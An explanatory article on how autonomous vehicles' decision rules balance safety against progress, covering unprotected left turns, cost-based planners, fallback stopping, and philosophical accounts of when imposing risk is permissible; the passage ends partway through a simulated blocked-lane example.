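# Moral caution and usefulness in the decision rules of autonomous vehicles

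## How an autonomous vehicle weighs safety against progress

An autonomous vehicle is a road vehicle whose software does all the driving, at least on some roads and in some conditions. Robotaxis, which carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, are the most familiar kind. Several times a second, the software uses a decision rule to select the vehicle's next movement. Engineers, regulators and philosophers disagree about how cautious this rule should be. Too little caution exposes people to injury, but too much can leave the vehicle standing in the road, where it holds up traffic and may become a hazard itself.

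In a country that drives on the right, a car turning left on a green light without a green arrow must give way to oncoming traffic and wait for a gap, even if a queue forms behind it. Engineers call this an unprotected left turn. In Popular Science's *Left turns are hard for self-driving cars and people alike*, Nathaniel Fairfield, a software engineer at Alphabet's robotaxi company Waymo, counts it among the trickiest things in driving.

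Human drivers differ widely in the gaps they accept. *Situation-Aware Left-Turning Connected and Automated Vehicle Operation at Signalized Intersections* (2019) cites a Californian study of 1,573 observations in which 15 per cent of the accepted gaps lasted 4.1 seconds or less, half lasted 6 seconds or less, and 80 per cent lasted 8.6 seconds or less. A car with a threshold of 8.6 seconds would reject about four in five of the gaps those drivers took, and in dense traffic it might reject every gap until the light changed.

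Even a long gap leaves some risk. *Safety Challenges for Autonomous Vehicles in the Absence of Connectivity* (2020) analyses a left turn with a partly blocked view. The car follows a quarter circle with a radius of 9 metres at 4.5 metres per second, so the arc of about 14 metres takes just over three seconds. Once the turn has begun, no evasive action guarantees safety in the worst case, even if the car started from the position in its lane with the best view. The decision rule must therefore set how high a chance of collision the car may accept in order to go, and whether that limit depends on the length of the queue.

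European Union rules for approving fully automated vehicles require the driving system to adapt to the traffic around it, for instance by not disrupting the flow, and to give the highest priority to protecting human life. In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global regulations for such systems, which, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), must drive at least as well as a competent human. A British proposal for the guidance on the UN text, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), treats waiting at an unprotected turn as normal interaction with traffic that does not breach the ban on unreasonable disruption.

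### From sensors to a chosen movement

The software in many autonomous vehicles works in stages: perception, classification, prediction and path planning (Berk, 2024, *How Will Self-Driving Cars Learn to Make Life-and-Death Choices?*).

1. Cameras, radar and laser sensors measure what is around the car, and the software sorts the objects into cars, cyclists, pedestrians and so on.
2. For each object the software predicts one or more paths over the next few seconds. An oncoming car may keep its speed, slow down or turn.
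3. The planner draws up a list of movements open to the car: stay at the line, creep forward, turn now, turn after the next vehicle.
4. The decision rule strikes out some of these movements, ranks the rest and selects one. The car begins to carry it out, and the cycle starts again with fresh measurements.

A rule for the fourth stage can be simple. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado, 2026) sets out 21 driving behaviours for automated vehicles and gives the unprotected left turn the highest safety load. The car may start the turn when the signal permits it, nobody is on a crosswalk in its path, and the time to collision with the oncoming vehicle is at least as long as a set threshold, which rises in poor visibility. Time to collision is the time until the two vehicles would meet if neither changed course or speed.

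A more general rule scores every movement by the harm it might bring. Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, gives a basic version:

f(X) = Σ s(x) · P(x | X)

X is one possible path, and x is an outcome that might follow from it. P is the probability of x if the car takes that path, s is the severity of x, and the sum runs over all the possible outcomes. The car takes the path with the lowest total.

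Suppose, with invented numbers, that turning now carries a one-in-a-million chance of a crash with a severity of 1,000, while waiting carries a one-in-ten-million chance of a bump from behind with a severity of 10. Multiplying chance by severity gives 0.001 for turning and 0.000001 for waiting, so the car waits. The result is the same at each later gap. Goodall's severity function covers property damage, injury and death, but not delay. Unless the rule also counts delay or sets a level of risk at which the car may go, the car could wait indefinitely. Goodall wrote the formula for unavoidable crashes. Where a crash can be avoided, Goodall sees no problem because the vehicle "selects the safest path and proceeds", but at a busy junction the safest choice is often to wait.

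A faulty prediction can make an autonomous vehicle stop unnecessarily, even when its decision rule is sound. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in a simulated copy of the University of Michigan's test track. In one run, the car had a green light for its left turn but slowed and stopped, blocking the traffic behind it. The prediction stage ignored traffic lights and had forecast that a car on the cross street would drive through its red light. Stopping was reasonable given that forecast, so a bolder decision rule would have been the wrong repair.

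Some newer systems are end-to-end, meaning that a single AI model does everything from perception to decision, without separate stages. A Japanese paper of October 2026, in a list of UN working documents kept by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), credits this design with flexible responses to traffic but warns that outsiders can see little of how the model reaches a decision. Such a vehicle still balances caution against progress, but the balance depends on what the model has learned and any checks the developer puts around it, so nobody can read it off as a threshold measured in seconds.

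### Who takes over when the software reaches its limits

SAE International's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines levels of driving automation from 0 (none) to 5 (full) by the roles of the human and the system. Up to Level 2, a human drives, with help. At Level 3, the software does all the driving in certain conditions, but a person in the vehicle must be ready to take over on request. A Level 4 vehicle needs no such person because, within its permitted area and conditions, it must bring itself to safety if something goes wrong. A Level 5 vehicle must do the same without limits on area or conditions.

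A backup human driver is of limited use for the decisions discussed here. Goodall cites American road-design guidance that allows a driver travelling at 100 kilometres per hour 200 to 400 metres, or 7 to 14 seconds, to take in an unusual situation and react. Those are upper-end distances, meant for complicated cases. But the left turn described above takes only about three seconds, so the person in the driver's seat of a Level 3 car will usually learn of a bad choice after the car has made it.

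An autonomous vehicle with no human ready to take over usually responds to trouble by stopping. Under European Union rules, a fully automated vehicle that reaches the limit of its permitted operating conditions, or suffers a serious fault, must perform a "minimal risk manoeuvre". It slows to a standstill, normally braking no harder than 4 metres per second squared, in the safest possible place given the surrounding traffic and the road. Surrounding traffic matters because stopping in a live lane carries its own risks. The vehicle may move off again only after its own checks or a human operator confirm that the cause has gone.

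### Limits, costs and two families of ethics

Designers can write a concern into a decision rule in two ways. One is a fixed limit, which engineers call a "hard constraint", that the chosen movement must satisfy whatever else is at stake. If the limit is "never enter a crosswalk while someone is on it", the planner discards every movement that would break it, however much time the movement would save.

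A cost is a penalty that counts against a movement but that other penalties can outweigh. Delay, hard braking and a slightly narrow gap can all be costs. The car chooses the movement with the lowest total cost, so a long enough delay may lead it to take a gap that it would otherwise have let pass.

The distinction resembles an older one in moral philosophy. Rule-based (deontological) ethics holds that some acts are wrong because they break a duty, even if they would lead to a better result. Outcome-based (consequentialist) ethics judges acts by their results. Goodall notes that both appeal to engineers, because computers are good at following rules and maximising functions, but finds neither adequate alone. No list of rules covers every situation on the road, and a literal ban on harm would rule out driving. Outcome-based scoring has to measure death, injury and vehicle damage on a single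 scale.

A vehicle's decision rules correspond only loosely to its designer's moral views. A designer who cares only about outcomes may still choose a fixed limit because it is easier to test, and one who believes in strict duties may let the vehicle trade passenger comfort against other goals.

### Avoiding harm, yielding and deferring

People who ask for a "cautious" vehicle may want it to avoid harm, meaning injury to people and damage to property. They may want it to yield, letting another road user go first. Or they may want it to defer, letting a person's order or judgement override its own decision.

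A car that yields when it must often avoids harm too, but not always. In the Michigan tests, the Autoware car had priority inside a roundabout over cars trying to enter. It kept to that priority and reacted only once another car was already in its path. Several crashes followed, although the car had broken no duty to yield. Liu and colleagues conclude that it should have been more careful with drivers who showed no intention of stopping.

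An autonomous vehicle can also be too courteous. Shinde and colleagues distinguish the legal duty to give way from the courtesy that road users expect of one another, which is harder to specify. Waymo's cars used to be very courteous. According to The Wall Street Journal's *Waymos Self Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025), a Waymo that reached a stop sign at the same moment as another car would wait, and nobody in a hurry wanted to be behind one. If the other driver would have stopped anyway, waiting delays traffic without preventing an injury.

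When a vehicle defers, a person with authority decides, and that person may favour the bolder movement. A passenger may tell a waiting car to go, or a police officer may wave it through a red light. The European rules require the vehicle to interact safely with police and to give passengers a way to request a stop, but they do not require it to obey every passenger. Remote staff may also give instructions. A British paper in the GlobalAutoRegs list distinguishes remote assistance, in which a person supplies information while the software continues driving, from remote driving, in which the person takes over the driving. Whether a vehicle becomes safer by deferring when its software is uncertain depends on how well the person can see the junction compared with the sensors, and on what the vehicle does while it waits for an answer.

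### Usefulness and overcaution

A decision rule is useful to the extent that it can get the vehicle to its destination without blocking traffic. Usefulness overlaps with what Shinde and colleagues call efficiency, which includes completing the trip and avoiding unnecessary stops. They treat safety, efficiency, comfort, and compliance with rules and norms as demands that apply together, with no order of priority, and consider efficiency the least well specified of the four in academic work.

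An autonomous vehicle is overcautious when the delay, obstruction or new danger its caution causes outweighs the risk it removes. Whether a wait is too long therefore depends on the conditions. An eight-second wait at a stop line may be sensible in fog but pointless on a clear morning when the road ahead is empty.

The Michigan results show how hard the comparison is to make. Liu and colleagues ran 91 versions of the unprotected left turn three times each and sorted the car's behaviour into five grades, from aggressive to ultra-conservative. Before the two cars' paths crossed, the Autoware car fell into the most cautious grade in 66 per cent of runs. It nevertheless collided in 2.56 per cent, or seven runs out of 273. Extreme caution in most encounters did not protect it in the rest. (Autoware.Universe is research software with an estimated crash rate about 1,000 times that of human drivers,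 so these figures are no guide to commercial robotaxis.)

At crosswalks the same car hit nobody, and in 140 of 150 runs it waited at least two seconds after the pedestrian had cleared its path before driving on. The tests did not cover congestion, so they are not enough to determine whether this wait was overcautious. If the pass mark counts only collisions, a car is never penalised for waiting.

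A slow car can also be dangerous. Motor1's *Arizona Woman Tries Waymo For The First Time* describes a robotaxi that crept into an oncoming lane during an unprotected left turn and stopped there, forcing approaching drivers to brake.

### Why ordinary driving matters more than the rare crash

Public discussion of the ethics of autonomous vehicles has often centred on unavoidable crashes in which the software determines who is hit. Such cases are real but rare. According to the 2009 US figures that Goodall reproduces, a vehicle was in a crash of any kind about once every 160,000 miles and in a fatal crash about once every 65 million miles, and few of those crashes can have involved a choice between victims. European Union rules also settle part of the dilemma by forbidding any weighting of lives by personal characteristics.

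The choice between waiting and going, by contrast, comes up on almost every city trip, at turns, crosswalks, merges and double-parked vans. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, the chief technology officer of the driving-software company Mobileye, told Berk that the trade-off between safety and speed affects "99% of the moral questions around autonomous vehicles". The figure is rhetorical, and his company sells a system for managing that trade-off, but he seems right that it accounts for most of these questions. The risk in any one turn is tiny, but a company's gap threshold applies at every such junction, in every car that runs the software. If the company raises the threshold from 6 seconds to 8.6, its cars go from refusing half of the gaps that the Californian drivers accepted to refusing four-fifths of them.

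## Why a ban on all risk would forbid driving

Any gap threshold leaves some chance of a crash. A company unwilling to accept that chance could instead give its cars a no-risk rule, which forbids any action with any chance of contributing to harm. Taken literally, this rule would keep a parked car off the road permanently. It would also forbid a car already in traffic from driving on, and might forbid it from stopping.

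### What "contributing to harm" can mean

Goodall describes an automated car stopped at a traffic signal, surrounded by queued vehicles, as a distracted truck driver approaches from behind. Whatever the car does, it will be in a collision. Suppose the car is a robotaxi and the truck hits it, injuring the passenger's neck. Whether the robotaxi contributed to that harm depends on which of five things "contributed to" means.

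If causing harm means injuring someone, the truck driver did that. If it means being in a collision, the robotaxi contributed, and a safety record that counts collisions would include this one. The robotaxi was not at fault, because it had stopped where the law required. But it slightly raised the probability of the injury by carrying a passenger into traffic, and it may have failed to prevent part of the injury if it had room to roll forward and reduce the impact.

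A rule based on one of these meanings can permit what a rule based on another forbids. The Autoware car's roundabout crashes, for example, would break a rule against collisions but not a rule against failing to yield. A car can also raise the probability of harm without hitting anything. In *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, Rowe describes a drunk driver, Beth, who narrowly misses a pedestrian, Adam. Adam is unhurt and never notices, but on several plausible accounts Beth has wronged him.

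Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, asks whether "risking" harm means raising its probability or contributing causally to it, and leaves the question open. The two meanings differ in practice when a robotaxi takes home someone who would otherwise have driven drunk. The trip lowers the chance that a pedestrian on the route will die that night, but if the robotaxi kills a pedestrian, it has contributed causally to the death. A rule against raising the overall probability of harm would permit the trip, but the no-risk rule would forbid it because that rule depends only on what might result from the car's own action.

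### The car that refuses to shift into gear

The best-known no-risk rule for machines comes from Isaac Asimov's fictional three laws of robotics, which Goodall rewords for vehicles. Under the first, an automated vehicle must not injure anyone or, through inaction, let anyone come to harm. Under the second, it must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first. Under the third, it must protect its own existence unless that conflicts with the other two.

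Asimov wrote his laws of robotics as a literary device to expose the flaws in such a system, and Goodall uses them for the same purpose. A machine applies its rules literally. A car under the first law "may refuse to shift into gear", because leaving the driveway and entering traffic carries some risk of injuring somebody. A passenger's order to drive would not override this, because the first law takes precedence over the second. Goodall cites a parallel from Wallach and Allen, in which a surgical robot that must never cause harm cannot make the first cut in a life-saving operation.

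The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Every movement a vehicle makes in traffic carries some chance of contributing to harm.
2. The no-risk rule forbids any action that carries any chance of contributing to harm.
3. The no-risk rule therefore forbids every movement in traffic.

The second premise only restates the rule, so the argument depends on the first, which robotics research supports. Fraichard and Asama, whom Goodall cites, defined an "inevitable collision state" as one from which a robot will eventually hit something whatever path it takes. For example, a car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour that can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs about 12 metres to stop. If it is 10 metres from a wall and cannot steer around it, a collision is already inevitable. A planner can check every candidate path and discard those that lead into such a state, a method that works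 well when the obstacles are walls.

People are harder to plan for because they move. Suppose someone might step out from behind a parked van 2 metres ahead. Even if the car reacted instantly, it could stop in time only if it were travelling at about 20 kilometres per hour or less, and the safe speed falls towards zero as the car approaches the van. If the car had to be safe against anything a hidden pedestrian might do, it could never pass. Fraichard and Asama acknowledge that even perfect sensors cannot guarantee safety among unpredictable drivers, pedestrians and animals, and Mobileye's engineers offer a proof that absolute safety is impossible. Engineers therefore model how others will probably behave and have the car avoid states of moderate or high risk.

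A ban on any risk of contributing to harm would still forbid driving if "contributing" meant being at fault. A car may drive for years without being to blame for a crash, but its sensors, steering and software can all fail, so every trip carries some chance of fault. The rule fails because it bans any risk, however the designer defines contributing to harm.

Goodall calls adding exceptions "a somewhat futile task", because no list could cover every situation and somebody would have to decide what is right in each one. The engineers Chris Gerdes and Sarah Thornton instead proposed replacement laws that deal with collisions.

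### When stopping is risky too

A car that stays in the driveway endangers nobody on the road, but once it is moving, even stopping can be dangerous. Hard braking may cause a skid on a wet road, or a rear-end crash if another vehicle is close behind. Steering around a small obstacle, or even driving over it, may be safer. Goodall adds that a literal ban on harm would prohibit sudden braking even to avoid a collision, because braking can give the occupants whiplash. A car can also be in danger while standing still, for example in a queue at a traffic signal.

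These cases extend the argument:

4. In some situations, braking or standing still also carries a chance of contributing to harm.
5. A no-risk rule that covers inaction as well as action forbids braking and standing still in those situations.
6. In those situations, the rule forbids everything the car could do.

A rule that forbids all movement is useless, but a car can at least obey it by staying at home, whereas no car can obey a rule that forbids every option. The planner would reject every movement on its list and have nothing left to rank. The car would still do something, because its programmers would have written a fallback for an empty list, probably to brake. That fallback would then determine what the car does in the hardest cases, and the no-risk rule would not justify it.

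Limiting the rule to actions, so that standing still is always allowed, does not clearly avoid this problem. When a car stays at the line, its planner has selected that option just as it might have selected the turn, so calling the result inaction is hard to defend.

The designer could instead tell the car to choose the least risky option. That removes the contradiction, but the car would again wait endlessly at the left turn. To get the car moving, the designer needs to specify which risks one party may impose on another.

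### The paralysis problem

Moral philosophers ran into the same problem when thinking about rights. In 1974 Robert Nozick asked how small a chance of harm must be before imposing it no longer violates a person's rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) argues that the threshold cannot be zero, because if a person had a right against every act that raised their risk of death, nobody could drive in the town where that person lived. The objection that such a right would forbid nearly every ordinary activity is known as the paralysis problem.

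Dropping the right against risk altogether also causes problems. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, imagines that A plays Russian roulette on B, who is asleep. The chamber is empty, so B feels neither pain nor fear. Yet no amount of amusement could justify what A did, a bystander could have used force to prevent it, and a court could punish it. This suggests that A infringed a right of B's, and since B came to no harm, it seems to be a right against risk. But A also puts B at risk by making toast next door, because the toaster might start a fire. A satisfactory theory must forbid the roulette but permit the toast, just as it must forbid drunk driving but permit a sober trip to the shops.

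The Stockholm University project description *Towards a Risk-sensitive Account of Moral Rights* lists Nozick, Judith Jarvis Thomson, Peter Railton and Dennis McKerlie among those who doubted that rights theories could handle risk. Others have tried to show how these theories could do so.

### A probability threshold

One answer limits the right not to be put at risk to risks above a set probability. Any sensible threshold would forbid Russian roulette with a six-chambered revolver but allow a neighbour to make toast, which Smith estimates carries a risk on the order of one in billions.

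Nozick objects to allowing risks below a set probability because rights theories set no minimum size for harms that are certain. Stealing a penny violates the owner's rights even though the loss is tiny. Hansson replies that a theory need not treat a small chance of a great harm like a small harm, but agrees that the probability cutoff would have to come from outside a theory of rights.

Smith raises a further objection to a risk threshold. If the threshold is one in 500,000, and A picks at random from 100,000 six-chambered revolvers, only one of which holds a single bullet, then A's chance of killing B with one shot is one in 600,000. That is below the threshold, so A would be permitted to fire at B for fun.

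The other objection comes from David McCarthy. In a slightly adapted version of his case, a factory owner can dump a chemical in a pond, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of harming the only neighbour who uses it, or in a river, with a one-in-a-million chance of harming each of a million people downstream. If the threshold lies between those figures, only dumping in the pond infringes anyone's rights. Yet if the risks are independent, dumping in the river has a nearly two-in-three chance of harming somebody. A threshold applied to each person separately therefore favours spreading a risk across many people, even when that makes it much more likely that someone will be harmed.

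A single threshold also ignores the size of the disaster. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The Paralysis Argument*, imagine a button that brings a modest benefit and has a chance just below the threshold of killing one person. They then imagine that it has the same chance of killing a million people. It would be absurd to treat the two cases alike. A robotaxi company might face a similar difference between a fault in one car's brakes and a fault in an update sent to every car.

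### One trip or a million trips

Suppose that robotaxis kill one person per million hours of driving. This figure is invented but realistic in size, since American vehicles are involved in fatal crashes at a rate of one every 65 million miles, or one every 2.2 million hours at an average of 30 miles per hour. A 20-minute trip then has about a 1 in 3 million chance of killing somebody. A fleet that makes a million such trips a day kills one person every three days on average.

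| What is counted | Expected deaths |
|---|---|
| One second of driving | 1 in 3.6 billion |
| One 20-minute trip | 1 in 3 million |
| One car making 20 trips a day for a year | about 1 in 410 |
| The fleet for a day | 1 in 3 |
| The fleet for a year | about 122 |

The driving is equally safe in every row of the table. Hansson reports that the most commonly proposed thresholds below which a risk of death is of little concern are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000,000, and stresses that people accept these levels, which does not necessarily make them acceptable. Under either threshold, a single trip would pass and a car's year of driving would fail. If the fleet's deaths were averaged over a city of two million, each resident would face a risk of about 1 in 16,000 a year, which also fails. A threshold therefore has no definite meaning until someone chooses the unit, and a company free to choose would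 pick one small enough to pass, such as a second or a trip.

There is a case for judging risk by the individual trip rather than by the fleet's total deaths. A passenger orders one trip, and a pedestrian at a crosswalk meets one car. A limit on total deaths could also ban a large fleet and permit a small one with the same crash rate, and the large company could comply by splitting itself into a hundred firms. A million human drivers with the same crash rate would kill as many people as a fleet of a million cars, and few would conclude that each driver did wrong by setting out.

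But the company adopts one decision rule for every trip, so it can foresee the yearly deaths that will result from that single choice. If its engineers reduce the risk by 1 per cent, the gain on one trip is far too small to notice, but across the fleet it saves about one life a year.

The fleet is therefore the better unit for comparing one decision rule with another, or with the human driving it would replace. But an absolute limit on the fleet's total deaths works badly, because the total rises with the number of trips, however safe each trip is. A limit on deaths per hour or per mile avoids this problem and stops a company from making its risk look smaller by assessing each second of driving separately. Engineers who build numerical risk limits into a planner face the same choice of unit.

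### Overriding the right and paying compensation

McCarthy keeps the right against all imposed risk but denies that it is absolute. Suppose someone falls ill and can survive only by taking a drug that belongs to someone else, with no time to ask. Taking it infringes the owner's rights, but most people would allow it. McCarthy argues that a person may likewise impose a risk if the reasons for acting sufficiently outweigh the burden on those exposed. The right also weakens as the harm becomes less probable, so on this view a robotaxi trip infringes a great many rights, each of them very weak.

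Smith objects that this trivialises rights. People make toast for trivial reasons, so the neighbour's right would have to be even more trivial for those reasons to override it. The same problem arises for robotaxis, which take people to hospital but also to buy ice cream. If a wish for ice cream can override a right, the right has become one more factor in the calculation, and the designer is again weighing probabilities and severities.

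McCarthy says roulette differs from making toast because the roulette player intends to impose a risk, while the person making toast only foresees one. Smith replies with a case in which A's toaster is broken and somebody offers A a slice of toast for playing roulette on B with one of the 100,000 revolvers. A wants only the toast, but the act is still hardly better. Intention would also be an awkward test for a car, because its planner applies the same rule whatever its engineers intended.

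Another option is to permit the risk and require compensation for the harm. In the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*, Endörfer argues that prohibition is often indefensible and that compensation for the harms of highly beneficial activities is likely to be central to any compromise. With the figures above, a fund that paid $9 million for each death would need to collect $3 per trip.

Such a fund could support an injured person or a bereaved family, but it could not compensate the dead. It is also unclear what the payment is for. If exposing people to risk is itself wrong, the company owes something to everyone the car passes. For a trip that exposes 300 people equally, the $3 comes to one cent each, and finding and paying them all would cost so much that the trip might never happen. If the company pays only those it injures, the others receive nothing, and a right against risk hardly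 differs from a right against injury. Payment also does not show that the trip was acceptable. A company could pay its $3 every time and leave a dangerous fault unrepaired because the repair cost more.

### A fair exchange of risks

Hansson looks for a rule that permits traffic without letting one person's gain justify another person's danger. Adding up risks and benefits does not provide such a rule. Suppose a factory has a gas leak. The manager can send in the only competent repairer, who would then have a 90 per cent chance of dying, or release the gas and expose each of 10,000 neighbours to a one-in-a-thousand chance of death. Sending the repairer would result in fewer expected deaths, 0.9 against 10. Hansson argues that a rational manager may still refuse to do so, because it would be unfair to the repairer and infringe the repairer's rights.

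Hansson then considers the opposite extreme, where nobody may expose a person to a risk unless the benefit to that person outweighs it. This would stop all car traffic, because a resident of Stockholm gains nothing from a stranger's drive across the city. Hansson's solution is an exchange in which each may drive and expose the other to the same risk, which leaves both better off. Hansson extends this to exchanges of different risks, since someone may live near a factory whose product they never use but benefit from another factory far away. Hansson also adds a condition of fairness, because a society could otherwise put nearly all the danger on one class and give it barely any of the benefit. The resulting rule permits a risk only within an equitable system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed.

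Human driving fits the simple exchange of risks fairly well, at least between people who drive. A robotaxi company differs because a pedestrian who never drives imposes no comparable risk on it. The company would have to show that the pedestrian gains from the wider system, perhaps through safer streets or cheaper transport. Fairness would also matter if the company tested its cars in one district and sold most of its rides in another. Hansson calls the rule preliminary. Because it applies to whole practices, it could help a city decide whether to admit robotaxis, but it can't be used to decide whether a car should take a six-second gap.

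Asking everyone for actual consent to the risks of driving would not work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that each resident could veto every driver in town, which would create "a society of stalemates".

Steigleder (2012) argues in *Risk and Rights* that everyone has a right not to be exposed to a risk of relevant harm without sufficient reason, but also a right, within limits, to act in ways that put others at risk. A general ban on some kinds of risk would restrict people's freedom too much. This argument fits a human driver better than a robotaxi, which has no freedom to protect. A robotaxi trip would have to be justified by the passenger's freedom to travel, or by the company's freedom to do business, which seems a weaker reason for endangering strangers.

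### An appeal to normal circumstances

Smith keeps a threshold but measures risk differently. On the "normic" account, the risk that an act will lead to harm depends on how abnormal that harm would be, meaning how much it would need a special explanation. If B dies in Russian roulette, nobody needs to ask how it could have happened, because the bullet had to be in some chamber. That remains true with 100,000 revolvers. If B dies because A made toast, people will ask about the wiring, a gas leak, and why A did not put out the fire or raise the alarm.

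Smith ranks possible courses of events by how normal they are, with rank 0 for the most normal. The abnormality of a harm is the rank of the most normal course of events in which the act leads to the harm, minus the rank of the most normal one in which the act takes place. This difference is zero for roulette and large for toast. People have a right that others not perform acts for which it falls below a threshold.

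On this account, spreading risk among more people also has no advantage. If it would be normal for somebody downstream to be harmed, then some particular person must be harmed in a normal course of events. That person is therefore at high risk, however many others are downstream.

The test would permit an autonomous vehicle to make a trip if a death could occur only through something like a truck driver running a red light or a sensor and its backup failing together. It would forbid a left turn that would cause a crash unless the oncoming driver did something unusual. The idea resembles Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, Mobileye's set of formal driving rules, which lets a car rely on reasonable assumptions about other road users.

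The total number of deaths can still be high. Smith imagines a fence and penalties for trespass that keep people away from the polluted river. Anyone harmed would have had to get past the fence, which calls for an explanation, so the normic risk is low. But with enough people downstream, it may be more likely than not that somebody will be harmed. Similarly, each of the fleet's 122 deaths a year might have its own unusual cause, and on this account none of them might then infringe anyone's rights. Smith accepts this kind of result and holds that people who object to the total should appeal to something other than individual rights, such as expected harm.

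Perception software raises a problem that Smith does not discuss. Suppose a system fails to detect one pedestrian in ten million. If each failure has a special cause, such as rare glare on a wet road, the trip is like making toast and is permissible under the normic account. But if failures simply occur at that rate, and one was bound to happen eventually, the trip looks more like drawing a revolver from an enormous pile. It would be impermissible however low the rate, which would bring the designer close to the no-risk rule again. Engineers can often describe a failure either way afterwards, so the test needs a clearer account of what counts as a special explanation before it could guide the design of a car.

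### The argument from unforeseeable effects

MacAskill and Mogensen's Paralysis Argument has a similar name but concerns a different kind of harm. Its opening example is a drive to the supermarket to buy milk, but the argument would apply even if the drive carried no risk of a crash.

The drive slightly speeds up or slows down many other people's journeys. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a difference of a few milliseconds can change which of about 200 million sperm fertilises the egg. The drive therefore has a significant chance of changing who is born. Everything that person and their descendants do follows partly from the drive. MacAskill and Mogensen cite figures showing that the average American motorist has three to four road accidents in a lifetime and that three in every thousand accidents are fatal, so about one motorist in a hundred will be in a fatal accident.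 Over generations, the drive leads to many deaths and prevents others, and there is no reason to expect it to cause more than it prevents, or the reverse.

The expected deaths and rescues can cancel out under an outcome-based theory, but not under many rule-based theories, where doing harm is worse than allowing it and the reasons against harming someone are stronger than the reasons for providing an equal benefit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the drive will cause 100 distant deaths and prevent 100, and that causing a death counts twice as much as preventing one. The drive then starts with a deficit equal to 100 lives, which a carton of milk cannot make up. Someone who stays at home only allows harm and has no such deficit. These theories therefore imply that people should do as little as possible. MacAskill and Mogensen consider this absurd and use it as an objection to the theories.

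One reply, from James Lenman's view, is that effects even a conscientious person could not foresee should not count. MacAskill and Mogensen answer that "unforeseeable" cannot mean "below a fixed probability", because of the button that might kill a million people. An effect could also be called unforeseeable when nobody has any idea how the act could lead to it. Their example of a mysterious machine comes closer to this case. Pressing its button will, in some unknown way, lead to the death of a person in the front row, and is plainly doing harm. But unlike the driver, the person who presses it knows who will die.

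They also hold that a driver can still be responsible for a harm that comes about through other people's choices. An arms trader should not sell weapons to a murderous dictator, even if a competitor would sell them anyway.

One can also defend the drive as a fair gamble. For any particular person, it is as likely to bring distant benefit as distant harm, and the driver gets the milk, so nobody has grounds to complain beforehand. MacAskill and Mogensen respond with a case adapted from Frances Kamm. A community considers buying an ambulance with an on-board AI that prevents braking for a pedestrian when running them over would save a greater number of patients on board. Everyone is equally likely to be a patient or a pedestrian, so the ambulance may improve everyone's chances. They believe it would still be wrong for the community to use it, even in a world where the law requires every vehicle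 to be self-driving. The case is a serious objection to any decision rule that relies only on better odds for everyone. It is a weaker objection to the drive, because the ambulance's designers specify in advance when it will kill and the driver has no such plan, so a person can consistently reject the ambulance and accept the drive.

Staying still may also count as doing harm. In an example from Jonathan Bennett, an earthquake throws one person on top of another, who will suffocate unless the first person moves. Because of such cases, MacAskill and Mogensen are not fully confident that their argument requires immobility, but they expect any alternative it required to be almost as unattractive. Their preferred solution is to act for the sake of the very long-term future, so that large expected benefits can be weighed against the distant harms. This would require almost everything a person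 does to serve that aim.

The direct argument against the no-risk rule concerns people near the car, whose danger engineers can estimate and reduce. It applies only to a rule that forbids all risk. The Paralysis Argument applies even to a theory that permits some risk, provided the theory gives extra weight to harm done, and halving the crash rate would not weaken it. It also gives no reason to choose one movement over another when a car is at a junction. Waiting delays the queue behind the car, and turning may change the timing of the oncoming traffic. Either way, the car alters strangers' journeys by a few seconds, with later effects that nobody can trace.

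## Rules as fixed limits or as costs

A designer who gives up the no-risk rule still has to turn "do not hurt people" and "reach the destination" into something a planner can compute. The engineers Gerdes and Thornton argue that control theory can already express both demands, with moral rules as fixed limits and outcomes to be weighed as costs.

They start from optimal control, a method that engineers first developed for rockets. The controller searches for the steering, braking and acceleration with the lowest total cost over the next few seconds. For a car following its lane, the total might be

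J = C₁ Σ (distance from the intended path)² + C₂ Σ (change in steering angle)²

where the sums run over a series of moments in the near future. A larger C₂ makes the car steer gently and drift a little from its path, while a smaller C₂ makes it hold the path closely with sharper movements. Outcome-based ethics has the same structure.

Gerdes and Thornton doubt that a car can make decisions using costs alone. The car would have to estimate who would be hurt and how badly, using sensors that may not detect which way a pedestrian is facing. Very unequal weights also cause numerical problems. If hitting a pedestrian is weighted a million times as heavily as turning the wheel, the calculation can produce extreme or rapidly changing commands. A fixed limit on hitting pedestrians needs no such ratio and applies however sharply the car has to steer.

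### Three rules about collisions

Their proposed limits keep the ranked form of Asimov's laws but concern collisions instead of harm:

1. The vehicle must not hit a pedestrian or cyclist.
2. It must not hit another vehicle, unless avoiding that would break rule 1.
3. It must not hit any other object, unless avoiding that would break rule 1 or rule 2.

A planner can apply these rules if it can tell people, vehicles and other objects apart and predict where they will be. A rule against harm would also require it to predict injuries. Gerdes and Thornton also want to narrow the car's responsibility. A ban on allowing harm through inaction might require a car to drive into the path of a runaway truck to protect a stranger, whereas a ban on collisions would not.

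The drawback is that the rules don't account for how severe a collision is, so a car would have to wreck itself against a wall to avoid bruising a pedestrian's arm. Gerdes and Thornton accept that such results may be worse for society overall, but they expect unavoidable collisions to be very rare and think people may value a clear rule.

The rules also do not cover harm that a car causes without hitting anything. A car that swerves around an obstacle may leave the driver behind it unable to avoid a crash. Gerdes and Thornton suggest addressing this with communication between vehicles and further limits. The whiplash that Goodall worried about does not count as a collision either. A car that never moves obeys all three rules, so any reason to move has to come from the costs.

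### A blocked lane, step by step

Gerdes and Thornton simulated a car on a two-lane road with a shoulder, using the kind of algorithms that had already run on test vehicles.

1. While the lane is clear, the car follows its centre at a steady speed, and none of the limits affects it.
2. An obstacle then blocks the lane. The car can brake to a stop, pass on the left through the oncoming lane, or pass on the right over the shoulder.
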